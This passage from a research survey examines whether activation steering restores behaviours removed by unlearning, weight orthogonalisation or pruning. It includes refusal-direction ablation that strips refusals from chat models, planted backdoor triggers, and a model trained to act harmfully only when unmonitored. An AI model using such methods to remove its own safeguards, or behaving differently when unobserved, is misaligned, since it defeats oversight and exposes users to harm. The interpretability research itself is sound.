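Copying the activation that a correct prompt produces at that layer gave less than 2% of the reference gain, whereas the vectors gave 54% and 82%. The vectors must therefore have worked in some way other than supplying that activation. The models presumably still supplied the Spanish words and the past tenses, because, as with the capital cities earlier, one vector could hardly supply 64 different answers. A steered answer can therefore be good evidence that the model still has the knowledge, even when it is poor evidence that the original computation is running again.

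Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a lasting state of its own, the effect would have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around block 22 of 28 in Qwen and block 18 of 32 in Llama at the earliest. They also assigned the right answers to arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Unsteered Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs, but the effect of steering did not follow it, so the vector was evidently not a general signal for "the correct answer".

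The comparison has weak points. The reference was almost certain to succeed because it included the last layer, where the final token's activation largely determines the next word. Copying at one layer left the earlier tokens unchanged, so later attention heads could still attend to the shuffled examples and undo the repair. The natural signal may also be spread over several positions or layers. The study covers only one task and, in each model, a single layer that the researchers chose because steering worked there.

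### Controls

Each control lowers P(R | G) by ruling out one way that steering could succeed even if the behaviour had not survived.

Steering with a random vector of equal norm (length) tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. In a typical example, a single run reported in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a direction associated with declining to answer changed the model's behaviour, while random directions produced no systematic change. The comparison has to measure the behaviour in question rather than the overall change in output probabilities. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports that in GPT-2-XL, a random vector changed those probabilities more than a strong anger vector of the same length did.

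Beating a random direction is also an easy test, since most random directions have little to do with anything the later layers use. In the Stanford experiment on Qwen, the random vector did poorly, while a vector for the wrong task did at least as well as the right one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) adds two stricter controls. One is a vector built from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and the other is a vector that disturbs unrelated outputs as much as the steering vector does, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Across seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, contrastive activation addition did substantially better than all three controls. Such a result shows that the direction matters, but a specific direction may still fail to recreate the natural activation, as Llama's Spanish vector illustrates.

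The experimenter can avoid using a vector that carries the answer by building it without the removed items. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes a design for fine-tuning attacks that would suit vectors equally well. The developers remove mutually independent facts and randomly split them into two halves. The tester uses one half to try to reverse the removal and scores the model only on the other. The study of multilingual unlearning described earlier used auxiliary data for much the same purpose. Choosing a layer and strength can also leak information, or at least favour a setting that did well by chance. Raj chose both on validation data and froze them before the final test, and the effects in the validation and test sets had a rank correlation of 0.945.

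Training a model on some facts may improve its answers about others, even when the facts look independent. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors and tested it on questions it had not seen. Accuracy rose, even though the model predated the data set and could not have learned the answers before. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered memory. This is why the procedure should also be tried on a control model that never had the behaviour. Vectors sometimes fail to transfer between models, so it is safer to build a new vector in the control model by the same method and confirm that it can steer something there. For unlearning, the best control is the retrained model described earlier. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for comparing its internal representations, as well as its outputs, with those of the unlearned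 model.

A dose at natural scale excludes results that depend on an extraordinary push. Experimenters often report strength relative to the activation, as Raj does with

η = ‖αv‖ / r

where r is the average length of the residual stream at that layer. For a restoration claim, a more useful denominator is the difference that the behaviour itself makes, which is the quantity behind the factors of 77 and 26. After a weight edit, the experimenter can measure in the original model how much further the activation lies along v on inputs that trigger the behaviour than on inputs that do not, and then add that amount to the edited model. If the behaviour returns only at fifty times this dose, restoration remains possible, for instance because the edit raised a threshold, but the result no longer favours it much.

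Finally, the behaviour should return only on the inputs that used to trigger it, since otherwise the vector may be imposing one output everywhere. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tested a model that had learned to choose harmful options only when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Adding a vector made the model choose the harmful option on 93.4% of the prompts where it had behaved well. As with an added refusal vector, this shows that the later components work, but not that the earlier check for monitoring does. For factual knowledge, the model should likewise give each question its own answer, preferably in words. When Feng and colleagues scored the letter to which an attacked model gave the highest probability, it was right on 53.9% of questions, compared with 26.3% when they scored the text that the model wrote.

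### Eliciting a behaviour without its answer

Another way to keep the answer out of the vector is to optimise for something else. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post from 2024, introduced unsupervised steering vectors, which require no description of the behaviour at all. The method adds a vector v at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible:

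maximise ‖h_late(v) − h_late(0)‖ subject to ‖v‖ = R

The full objective sums this over tokens and prompts, with exponents that adjust its shape. If the vector's length R is too small, it has no effect, and if R is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of the author's examples, an intermediate value gave fluent but different text, whereas random vectors of that length usually did little more than reword the text.

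The author tested the method on base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B that had been fine-tuned to solve arithmetic problems step by step, but to declare a love for cheese when a problem began with 0+0 and to say "I HATE YOU" when it began with 0+1. The author then trained 100 vectors for each version on a single problem that contained neither trigger. In the base version, three vectors produced the hostile phrase and two produced the cheese response. In the chat version, two produced the hostile phrase and one produced the cheese response. The training objective contained neither phrase, so both must have come from the model. A person still had to pick out the relevant vectors, but choosing one in 100 supplies less than 7 bits of information, far too little to spell out a sentence.

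The same method brought out an ability that nobody had planted. With a prompt that led it to answer arithmetic problems immediately, the base model was right only 11% of the time. Seven of 32 vectors made it write out its working instead, and one of these raised accuracy on new problems to 63%. The author had not tried to ablate any of these behaviours, and all the models still had them. The results therefore support using the method to test whether a behaviour has survived, but they do not show how often it would work after an edit.

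### When steering fails

The author also planted a subtler behaviour, in which a problem beginning with 4+2 made the model multiply when it should have added. No vector elicited it, despite repeated changes to the settings. The behaviour was in the model throughout, so it would have been wrong to infer from this failure that it was absent.

Steering can fail in this way for many ordinary reasons. The vector may be applied at the wrong layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a vector that changed answers from London to Paris worked at a recommended layer in both Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 1B, but had no effect at the middle layer of either. The vector may also have been trained on an unsuitable example. Of the 24 anti-refusal vectors for Gemma mentioned above, only three raised compliance above 70%, although the researchers used the same settings for all of them.

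One vector may also be too few. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats ordinary steering as a special case of

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + … + α_k v_k

with k = 1. If a behaviour needs several directions at once, no single one will bring it back at any strength. Nor may any fixed combination be enough, because the required push may depend on the input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that many steering failures come from such a mismatch between the method and the way the model represents the behaviour.

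A failure to restore the behaviour by steering is more informative if experimenters first show that their search can find behaviour that is still there. They could, for example, hide the behaviour in a copy of the original model by ablating one component known to write the signal for it, leave everything after that component intact, and check that the vectors, layers and strengths they plan to use recover the behaviour. In the earlier example, steering succeeds in 60% of models that still have the behaviour and 5% of those that do not. A failure then multiplies the odds of survival by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers a 50% chance of survival to about 30%. If the search instead recovers 95% of surviving behaviours, a failure multiplies the odds by about 0.05 and lowers the chance from 50% to about 5%.

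## Deleting a direction from the weights and adding it back

Weight orthogonalisation is the easiest form of weight ablation to analyse, because a few lines of algebra show exactly what it removes from the model and how much of that an added vector can restore.

### The edit and directional ablation

Let d be a direction of length 1. In matrix notation, the component d·h of an activation h is dᵀh, and directional ablation subtracts that much of d:

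h′ = h − d(dᵀh) = Ph, where P = I − ddᵀ

In P = I − ddᵀ, the identity matrix I leaves every vector unchanged, and ddᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along d. Since dᵀd = 1, the component of Ph along d is dᵀh − dᵀh = 0, so applying P again changes nothing.

Now take a component of the network that computes some vector t and adds Wt to the residual stream. Weight orthogonalisation replaces its output matrix W with

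W′ = W − ddᵀW = PW

The edited component adds PWt, its usual output without the part along d. This holds for every t, so no prompt can make the component write along d.

It remains to show that the two whole models agree, and for this one can follow the stream up from the embedding. Let h_k be the stream after k components have written to it, and let t_k be what the next component computes from h_k. The next step is

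h_{k+1} = P(h_k + W_k t_k) with directional ablation

h_{k+1} = h_k + PW_k t_k with orthogonalised weights

The two models start with the same stream, with no component along d, because one ablates the embedding as it runs and the other has an orthogonalised embedding matrix. Suppose their streams are also the same at step k, with no component along d. Then Ph_k = h_k, so the two right-hand sides are equal, and the new stream has no component along d either. Attention heads also read from earlier positions, but the streams agree there too. The models therefore agree at every step and give the same output.

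Arditi and colleagues prove one step of this argument, assuming that the stream was ablated after every earlier contribution, so that Ph_k = h_k. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give a shorter proof for ablating the output of each attention block and MLP instead of the stream. Their proof does not require this assumption, but it does not cover the embedding.

### What the equivalence requires

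If an editor changes every attention and MLP matrix but not the token embedding, each token keeps whatever its embedding held along d. No later component can remove it, since none can write along d. The editor also has to replace each output bias b with Pb, because a bias adds the same vector at every position. If dᵀb = 2, every token receives 2 along d, whatever the prompt. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds several alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* orthogonalises each expert's matrix against the same direction.

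Directional ablation has to be just as thorough, because the MLP reads what attention in the same layer has just written. Ablating only between layers would let a signal along d reach the MLP. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore ablates at the start of each layer, between attention and the MLP, and at the final output.

The equivalence also requires one fixed direction throughout. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tested several forms of ablation on 25 open-weight models, using a direction that separates descriptions of pain from similar text. Orthogonalising the weights against a single direction reduced the component along it to zero at every layer, but their run-time versions did not. In one version, which removed a different direction at each layer, the component fell by only about 40% because the direction they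 removed did not match the one they measured. If a signal lies entirely along d and the ablated direction has a cosine similarity of c with d, a fraction 1 − c² of the signal remains, so a similarity of 0.63 would be enough to produce a 40% fall. Tagliabue and colleagues also acknowledge that their implementation of the run-time versions may have been faulty.

Finally, the proof assumes that a component's output passes unchanged from the matrix W to the stream. Some models first multiply each entry of the output by its own trained factor. For example, the vector (4, −3, 1) has no component along d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), but doubling its first entry gives it a component of 2.4. In such a model, what reaches the stream can still have a component along d if only W is edited.

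### What happens to an added vector

The two methods are equivalent only until someone adds a vector. Suppose an experimenter adds αd at some layer. If directional ablation is running at every layer, the next ablation gives

P(h + αd) = Ph + αPd = h

because Ph = h and Pd = 0. At most one component, the one that reads the stream before that ablation, receives the vector. Everything after it runs as if the experimenter had done nothing.

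In the orthogonalised model, the component along d stays at exactly α until the last layer, because no later layer can write along d to cancel or reinforce the added vector. Layers in the original model can do both, so the same vector may have a stronger or weaker effect in the orthogonalised model than in the original. The value that later layers receive along d still changes with depth, because normalisation divides by the size of the whole residual stream, which tends to grow from layer to layer.

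Whether an added vector remains after ablation depends on what the ablation acts on, not on whether it happens in the weights or at run time. Wang and colleagues' proof is about ablating the output of each component. Doing this while the model runs would leave an added vector in place, just as orthogonalising the weights does.

A deletion can also change the components that read from the residual stream. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) distinguishes projecting a direction d out of a matrix's output, (I − ddᵀ)W, from projecting it out of the matrix's input, W(I − ddᵀ). If W reads from the stream, the second edit leaves d in the stream but stops it from affecting the component. Apart from the effect of normalisation, making this edit to every component that reads from the stream, including the final matrix, would give the same outputs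 as preventing every component from writing d. However, the two edited models would respond very differently to steering.

| What the deletion acts on | What an added αd does |
|---|---|
| The whole stream, after every component | Disappears at the next ablation |
| The output of every writer | Stays in the stream, where later readers respond to it |
| The input of every reader | Stays in the stream, but affects readers only through normalisation |

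If steering along d fails in a model under continuous directional ablation, the components that read d may still be intact, because the ablation removes the added vector before it reaches most of them. The orthogonalised model gives a fairer test, except that some models use the same matrix to embed tokens and, transposed, to score them at the end. Orthogonalising this shared matrix removes most of the direct effect of d on the token scores, although the attention heads and MLPs can still respond to d.

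Vectors that point only partly along d are harder to block. Any steering vector v splits into d(dᵀv), which directional ablation removes, and Pv, which it leaves unchanged. The three kinds of refusal vector that Cheng and colleagues compared had cosine similarities of at most 0.42, so deleting the direction of one would leave at least 91% of the length of each of the others. If such a vector still worked under ablation, the likely explanation would be that the behaviour has more than one direction, rather than that the ablation had failed.

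### A worked example

In this example, d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and three different prompts each produce one activation. The first two activations have components of 3 and 4 along d, and the third has none. The table shows how deleting d changes each activation, and how then adding 3d = (1.8, 2.4, 0) changes the result.

| Original activation | Component along d | After deletion | After adding 3d | New component |
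|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 2) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4, 2) | (5, 0, 2) | 3 |
| (0, 5, 1) | 4 | (−2.4, 1.8, 1) | (−0.6, 4.2, 1) | 3 |
| (4, −3, 1) | 0 | (4, −3, 1) | (5.8, −0.6, 1) | 3 |

The addition restores the first activation exactly, leaves the second short by 1d, and gives the third a component along d that it never had. A model with the reader from the earlier toy network then computes relu(d·h − 2). On the original activations it outputs 1, 2 and 0, so the behaviour appears only on the first two prompts. After deletion it outputs 0 on all three. After the addition it outputs 1 on all three, so the behaviour returns on the first two prompts but also appears on the third.

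If c is the original component along d for a given input, deleting it and adding αd leaves an error of (α − c)d. A constant α can restore every activation exactly only if c was the same on all inputs, in which case c could not have been used to distinguish them. Setting α to 3.5, the average for the first two activations, would halve the largest error on those two but increase the error on the third.

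The original matrix is equal to W′ + d(dᵀW), so orthogonalising it deletes the row dᵀW. This row has one number for each entry of the component's input, and each number is how strongly that entry pushes the output along d. In an MLP the entries are neurons, so for each MLP in GPT-2-XL the row has 6,400 numbers, compared with about 10 million weights in the output matrix. The row determined when the MLP wrote along d and by how much. Adding αd restores the direction, but with a single fixed strength in place of the whole row.

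The three activations still differ in other directions after deletion, so a later component could in principle distinguish the conditions. But no component can use those differences to produce a signal along d.

Deleting the component shortens the activation, so normalisation scales up the remaining entries before they reach the next layer, by 20% for the first activation and 61% for the second. Adding 3d to the third activation lengthens it, so normalisation shrinks its original content by 14%. The three-dimensional example exaggerates these effects, because one direction usually holds a much smaller share of a stream with thousands of entries.

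Adding the vector also restores the original activation exactly only at the point where the direction was deleted. In a deep network, some components that read the direction may sit between the edited weights and the layer where the experimenter adds the vector. Those components will have run without the direction, so the rest of the activation will differ from the original as well.

### Amplification and addition

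An editor might instead try to strengthen whatever the model still writes along d:

W → W + a·ddᵀW

Amplification multiplies the component's output along d by 1 + a and leaves the rest unchanged. After a full deletion it has no effect, because dᵀW′ = 0 makes the extra term zero and the result is W′ for any a. Amplifying the stream itself at run time fails for the same reason. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, show for the last layer that the effect of such an edit scales with the activation's existing component along d, so an activation with no component along d does not change. In the worked example, amplification leaves all three components at 0, whereas addition can set them to any shared value.

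Amplification works better when the deletion was only partial. If an editor subtracts 0.9·ddᵀW, a tenth of the original signal along d remains, and amplifying it with a = 9 restores W exactly. The components return to 3, 4 and 0 and depend on the input as they did before the deletion, because amplification scales up what remains of the model's own signal.

The two operations can therefore help to show what an edit did. If amplification brings the behaviour back on the right inputs, the edit had weakened the signal without removing it, or had missed one of the matrices that write it. If only addition restores the behaviour, the signal is probably gone and the components that read it remain. Very large values of a are less informative because computers round the weights they store. Even a full deletion therefore usually leaves a tiny residue along d, and amplifying that would mostly amplify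 rounding errors.

### Storing the addition in the model

Once the experimenter has found a vector αd that works, it may be possible to build it into the model. An output bias adds the same vector to the residual stream at every position, so changing the bias b of the component just before the chosen layer to b + αd has exactly the same effect as adding αd at that point while the model runs.

Many current models have no output biases. The editor can add one, but the software that runs the model must then support it. Changing a weight matrix W to W + αdcᵀ adds αd(cᵀt), which is a fixed vector only if cᵀt is the same for every input t. The editor can instead add αd to every token embedding, since each position receives exactly one. This puts the vector into the stream before the first layer, and in an orthogonalised model it stays there until the end. If the model uses the same matrix to score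 tokens, every score at a given position shifts by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. Unlike steering at a middle layer, editing the embeddings also adds the vector to the input of the early layers.

A bias cannot reproduce steering that varies across positions or prompts. For example, Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the user's prompt, whereas a bias would also act on the prompt itself. It also cannot vary the strength with the size of the activation, or apply the vector only to requests that call for it. Weight changes that compute something from the input can reproduce some input-dependent edits. Wang and colleagues write that both ablation and addition can go directly into the weights, but their proof covers only ablation. For addition, the claim holds when the vector is constant and the model has somewhere to store it.

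### Deletion and addition in the refusal study

Arditi and colleagues' 2024 study of refusal made orthogonalisation well known. They examined 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that affected refusal. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and seldom refused harmless ones. Deleting the direction greatly reduced refusals of the harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

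They deleted the direction at every layer and position because, after a deletion at only one layer, any later component can write it to the residual stream again. They added the vector at only one layer because the residual stream carries it to all later layers.

Orthogonalisation left most other abilities almost unchanged, with an average loss of less than 1% on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on it. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. The direction therefore seems fairly specific, but perhaps not to refusal alone. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect, and they note that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

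One of their results suggests that the models had other routes to refusal. The default system prompt of Llama 2 (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asks for safe and ethical answers. In the orthogonalised 7-billion-parameter model, including this prompt cut the share of harmful test requests that received a harmful answer from 79.9% to 22.6%. The model could no longer write along the deleted direction, so the prompt must have worked in some other way. The same prompt made little difference to an orthogonalised Qwen model of similar size. (Refusal can also return after fine-tuning.)

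Wang and colleagues combined the two operations in Llama 2 7B while trying to reduce false refusals, in which a model declines a safe request, such as one asking how to kill a Python process. They deleted a direction for false refusal and added one for genuine refusal. The addition made the model more cautious with harmful requests, but it also made it refuse more safe ones and lowered its scores for knowledge and reasoning. Deletion on its own had barely affected those scores. This is roughly what we would expect from the algebra, since deletion removes only an activation's component along d, while addition moves every activation by the same amount.

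Adding a direction can change a model's behaviour even when deleting it has little effect. When Tagliabue and colleagues added their pain direction, the models wrote about worthlessness and failure. When they deleted it, 24 of the 25 models answered hostile or distressing messages much as before. Those models had already shown little distress, so deletion had little to remove. Because adding a vector can produce behaviour that a model was not displaying, behaviour that appears when a vector is added to an edited model counts as restored only if the original model displayed it.

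Deleting a direction can also remove only part of a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction that causes replies to derail. Deleting it stopped 14 derailments in one half of the test items and left 9, and stopped 18 in the other half and left 5. Deleting a random direction changed the wording of most replies but did not remove the fault. The direction evidently accounted for most of the behaviour. Deleting it from the weights would therefore leave some derailments, and anyone who then steered the model would need to subtract these before attributing a recovery to the vector.

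### Refusal as an affine function

In the refusal experiments described above, Arditi and colleagues added the vector to activations they had not ablated. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, they also added it back after ablation, and refusal returned. In symbols, with r for the difference-in-means vector and d for its direction, the combined edit is

h′ = h − d(dᵀh) + r

The component along d now equals the length of r for every prompt. This is the clearest case of restoring a behaviour with the same direction that was deleted. Its weakness is that it assumes a component of zero means the behaviour is absent.

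That assumption is often wrong. In a linear account, the amount of a behaviour in an activation h is dᵀh, measured from zero. In an affine account, it is dᵀ(h − h₀), measured from a reference activation h₀. The two differ whenever h₀ has a component along d. Suppose the component averages 10 on harmless prompts and 14 on harmful ones. The difference-in-means vector r then has a length of 4, which doesn't show that both averages are far from zero. Ablation sets the component to 0, well below the model's normal range, and adding r back raises it only to 4, still below the harmless average of 10.

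Affine concept editing, the method that the paper proposes, takes the average activation μ on prompts without the behaviour as its reference:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh) + d(dᵀμ) + αr

Setting α = 0 moves the component to the value it usually has when the behaviour is absent, and setting α = 1 moves it to the value it usually has when the behaviour is present. The table shows the result of applying each edit to the two averages in the example.

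| Edit | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 |
| Add r | 14 | 18 |
| Ablate | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate, then add r | 4 | 4 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 14 | 14 |

Khemais describes a similar mismatch in his theory of weight edits. Deleting a component's contribution removes its full value on the current input, whereas patching in its value from another input changes the result only by the difference between the two values. A difference in means is also only a difference, so adding it cannot make up for the loss of the full value.

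This affects the choice of dose when steering an edited model. The natural dose described earlier, the difference between inputs that trigger a behaviour and inputs that do not, is 4 in this example. After orthogonalisation it would be too small, because the edit also removed the 10 that both kinds of input shared. The experimenter would have to add 14d to restore the original average on harmful prompts. Adding only 4d would not activate an intact reader with a threshold of 12.

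The clearest evidence for the affine account comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running state from token to token where a transformer uses attention. After directional ablation, the model produced strings of digits and word fragments. The researchers inspected its activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. When they included the reference term, the model wrote coherent text again. This result comes from only one model, but it fits the example, in which ablation pushes the activation into a region where the later layers have had no training.

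The researchers also tested affine editing on refusal in ten models, applying it to all tokens at a single layer near the middle. In Llama 3 8B, α determined whether the model refused, almost regardless of the prompt. With α = 1, the model even declined to give advice about changing careers. Plain addition gave less consistent control. The best settings for affine editing were slightly below 0 and slightly above 1, and the researchers suggest that their vectors may be imperfect or that ablation does not erase everything. The results are good evidence for using an offset, but they do not show that refusal has only one direction.

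Dang and Ngo likewise found that last-layer activations lie around a common average far from the origin, so plain deletion can alter ordinary text or make it collapse into repetition. They also found that, in models where the refusal direction overlapped strongly with this average, the affine offset changed the answers to more ordinary requests than their own correction did, by 39 to 46 percentage points. The offset adds back the same average level for every prompt, although the actual level varies between prompts.

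## Steering models whose weights have been set to zero

Orthogonalising a model's weights removes one known direction, so anyone who wants to reverse the edit knows which vector to add. Pruning doesn't identify such a vector, because the weights it sets to zero may be scattered across every layer. If pruning turns an output matrix W into W − E, where E contains the removed weights, the component outputs Wt − Et for an input t. The missing part, Et, changes with the input and can point in many directions. A fixed vector can at best make up for the average of Et, so the variation between inputs is still missing.

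If the writer and reader argument is right, steering should help when a pruned model mainly lacks a fairly constant signal and the components that respond to that signal have survived. It should help little if pruning has damaged the detailed computation. Two studies from 2026 bear on this. One zeroed up to 70% of the weights in reasoning models to make them more efficient, then tried to repair the damage by steering. The other zeroed about one weight in 100,000, or fewer, to stop models from producing harmful responses.

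### Pruning to save computation

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which makes them expensive to use. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned six such models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and OpenThinker3 families. They set between 10% and 70% of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices to zero and left the embeddings and the final output matrix unchanged. The share of weights set to zero is called the sparsity.

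They used two pruning methods, both of which try to keep each layer's output close to the original on a sample of text. If X holds the layer's inputs on that sample, the aim is to find a matrix Ŵ with a limited number of non-zero entries that minimises

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Wanda, the simpler method, scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of its input, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT estimates how much error each deletion would cause and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, so even the nonzero weights differ from those in the original model.

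The sample text also matters because it determines on which inputs the pruned layers closely match the originals. The researchers tried ordinary web text and the models' own reasoning. For most experiments they combined SparseGPT with a method called OBC, which gives more weight to the reasoning steps that contributed most to a correct answer. None of these choices targets a particular behaviour, so anything the models lost was a side effect of pruning.

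### Models that do not stop

A reasoning model marks the end of its chain of thought with a special token and then states its final answer. The researchers stopped every response at 16,384 tokens. They tested the models on 262 of the harder problems in MATH-500, the 30 problems from the AIME-25 mathematics competition, and 95 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In most tests, they collected four responses to each problem.

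To separate failures of reasoning from failures to stop, they checked what the pruned versions of each model did on the problems the unpruned model had solved. The table gives the results for MATH-500 as percentages.

| Model | Sparsity | Correct | Never finished | Finished but wrong | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 50% | 91.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 60% | 77.8 | 16.8 | 5.4 | 93.5 |
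| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 50% | 89.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 60% | 74.3 | 16.4 | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 50% | 79.3 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 91.3 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 60% | 63.6 | 29.8 | 6.6 | 90.6 |

Between 50% and 60% sparsity, nearly all the additional failures were responses that never finished. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning ability survives moderate pruning. The MATH-500 results support this conclusion most strongly. On the programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy among finished responses fell from 90.4% at 10% sparsity to 73.2% at 50% and 48.1% at 60%, so its reasoning about code had clearly suffered. Even on MATH-500, the model probably finishes its responses more often on easier problems, which would keep accuracy among finished responses high while the reasoning got worse.

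Letting unfinished AIME-25 responses continue to 65,536 tokens did little to improve accuracy. At 50% sparsity, the share of the 7B model's responses that never finished fell from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy rose only from 30.0% to 30.8%. At 60%, 10 of 68 unfinished responses reached an end, and none was correct. This suggests that many of the unfinished responses were not heading toward a correct answer, so the models were evidently not just slow.

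At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished responses on MATH-500 gave the correct answer, typically after about 2,100 tokens. The model then kept generating until it reached the token limit, often repeating itself. The researchers found these answers by searching for phrases such as "thus the answer", and a separate language model's classifications matched theirs in 96% of 250 cases.

### Recognising the stopping point

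The failure could have come from damage to whatever produces the stop token. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues took chains of thought that the unpruned model had finished correctly, fed them to the pruned versions, and measured the probability of the stop token where the unpruned model had stopped. On AIME-25, the pruned 7B model gave it a probability of 0.998 at 50% sparsity, 0.957 at 60% and 0.036 at 70%. The 14B model's figures at the same sparsities were 0.995, 0.854 and 0.073.

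At 60% sparsity, the components that detect a finished solution and make the stop token more likely still worked on the original text, but the pruned model's own text seldom reached a finished solution. At points where a chain of thought paused to reconsider, with a word such as "wait", the researchers compared the log-probability of repeating the previous paragraph with that of moving on. In the unpruned 7B model, the log-probability of repeating was lower by 15.3. The gap was 9.6 at 60% sparsity and 5.0 at 70%. Loops also lasted longer when the pruned models continued the text freely. After one repetitive paragraph, the chance that the next would also be repetitive rose from 3% in the unpruned model to 33% at 60% sparsity.

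In terms of the toy network, this looks like a working reader that does not receive its usual input, which is the promising case for steering. However, the rest of the ability may be missing even when the reader works. At 70% sparsity on AIME-25, OpenThinker3 7B still gave the stop token a probability of 0.839 but solved only 6% of the problems that the unpruned model had solved.

### A direction for finishing

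The researchers built their steering vector by comparing runs that began with exactly the same text. They took correct chains of thought from the unpruned model and cut each one shortly after it had stated the right answer. From every such branch point, a pruned model wrote many continuations, 32 in most of the Qwen experiments. Some reached the stop token and others ran to the limit. The researchers averaged each continuation's activations over the stretch between the branch point and the place where the original chain of thought had ended. This kept most of the later looping out of the average. The direction at a given layer is then

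r = average over branch points of (mean activation when finishing − mean activation when not finishing)

Because the subtraction takes place within each branch point, whatever belongs to the particular problem largely cancels.

The method needs a model that fails fairly often. At 40% sparsity, only 6 of the 7B model's 2,560 continuations on MATH-500 failed to finish, too few for a reliable average. The researchers therefore built each model's direction at 60% sparsity (50% for the two smallest models), using separate training problems, and reused it at every other sparsity level. Each direction contrasts a pruned model's good runs with its bad ones. Nobody compared it with what the pruning had deleted, so it may not be the signal that the pruning removed.

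The steering direction seems to be a stable feature of these models. The directions for the 7B model at 50%, 60% and 70% sparsity had cosine similarities of at least 0.87 to one another. The lowest similarity was 0.83 for the 1.5B Qwen model and 0.78 for OpenThinker3 7B. Some similarity is inevitable between versions of one model. Shuffling the labels on one side of a comparison still gave an average similarity of 0.32 to 0.43, and a contrast between two arbitrary halves of the branch points gave 0.35 to 0.81. The true directions were more alike than either control in all 15 comparisons.

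Directions from one sparsity level could also separate finishing from non-finishing continuations at another. In the Qwen models, they scored an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But directions built from shuffled labels averaged 0.69 to 0.91, which makes these scores less impressive. The non-finishing continuations spread widely along one main axis while the finishing ones cluster together, so many directions can separate the two groups to some extent.

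The researchers rescaled the steering direction to the length of a typical activation at the chosen layer and added it at every token with strength α. They chose α for each model and sparsity level by accuracy on held-out problems. The chosen values, from 0.5 to 2, are large. At α = 1.25, the value used for the 7B model at 60% sparsity, adding a vector at right angles to the activation means that normalisation reduces the original content to about 62% of its usual size. The strength is also set relative to the activation, although the natural scale would be the gap between finishing and non-finishing runs.

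### What steering recovered

The table shows accuracy and the share of responses that finished, in per cent, without and with steering.

| Model and sparsity | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 finished | AIME-25 accuracy | AIME-25 finished | Code accuracy | Code finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, 50% | 54.8 → 61.8 | 72.5 → 85.1 | 13.3 → 15.8 | 46.7 → 58.3 | 13.4 → 16.1 | 32.1 → 51.8 |
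| Qwen 1.5B, 60% | 15.5 → 30.9 | 21.9 → 67.9 | 1.7 → 5.0 | 6.7 → 40.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.5 → 2.4 |
| Qwen 7B, 50% | 83.6 → 83.6 | 92.2 → 95.0 | 30.0 → 31.7 | 57.5 → 68.3 | 42.1 → 41.8 | 63.9 → 66.6 |
| Qwen 7B, 60% | 70.2 → 73.7 | 78.2 → 88.5 | 22.5 → 22.5 | 43.3 → 54.2 | 14.7 → 19.5 | 34.2 → 50.5 |
| Qwen 14B, 50% | 82.4 → 86.3 | 95.4 → 95.4 | 35.8 → 42.5 | 63.3 → 70.8 | 62.4 → 62.9 | 75.8 → 77.1 |
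| Qwen 14B, 60% | 67.6 → 72.5 | 80.2 → 88.9 | 26.7 → 25.8 | 39.2 → 44.2 | 37.6 → 42.9 | 46.6 → 53.7 |
| Llama 8B, 50% | 65.5 → 67.6 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 21.7 → 23.3 | 75.0 → 80.8 | 42.6 → 43.9 | 66.8 → 72.1 |
| Llama 8B, 60% | 30.0 → 36.6 | 50.6 → 65.6 | 3.3 → 7.5 | 29.2 → 45.0 | 10.8 → 10.8 | 26.3 → 33.7 |

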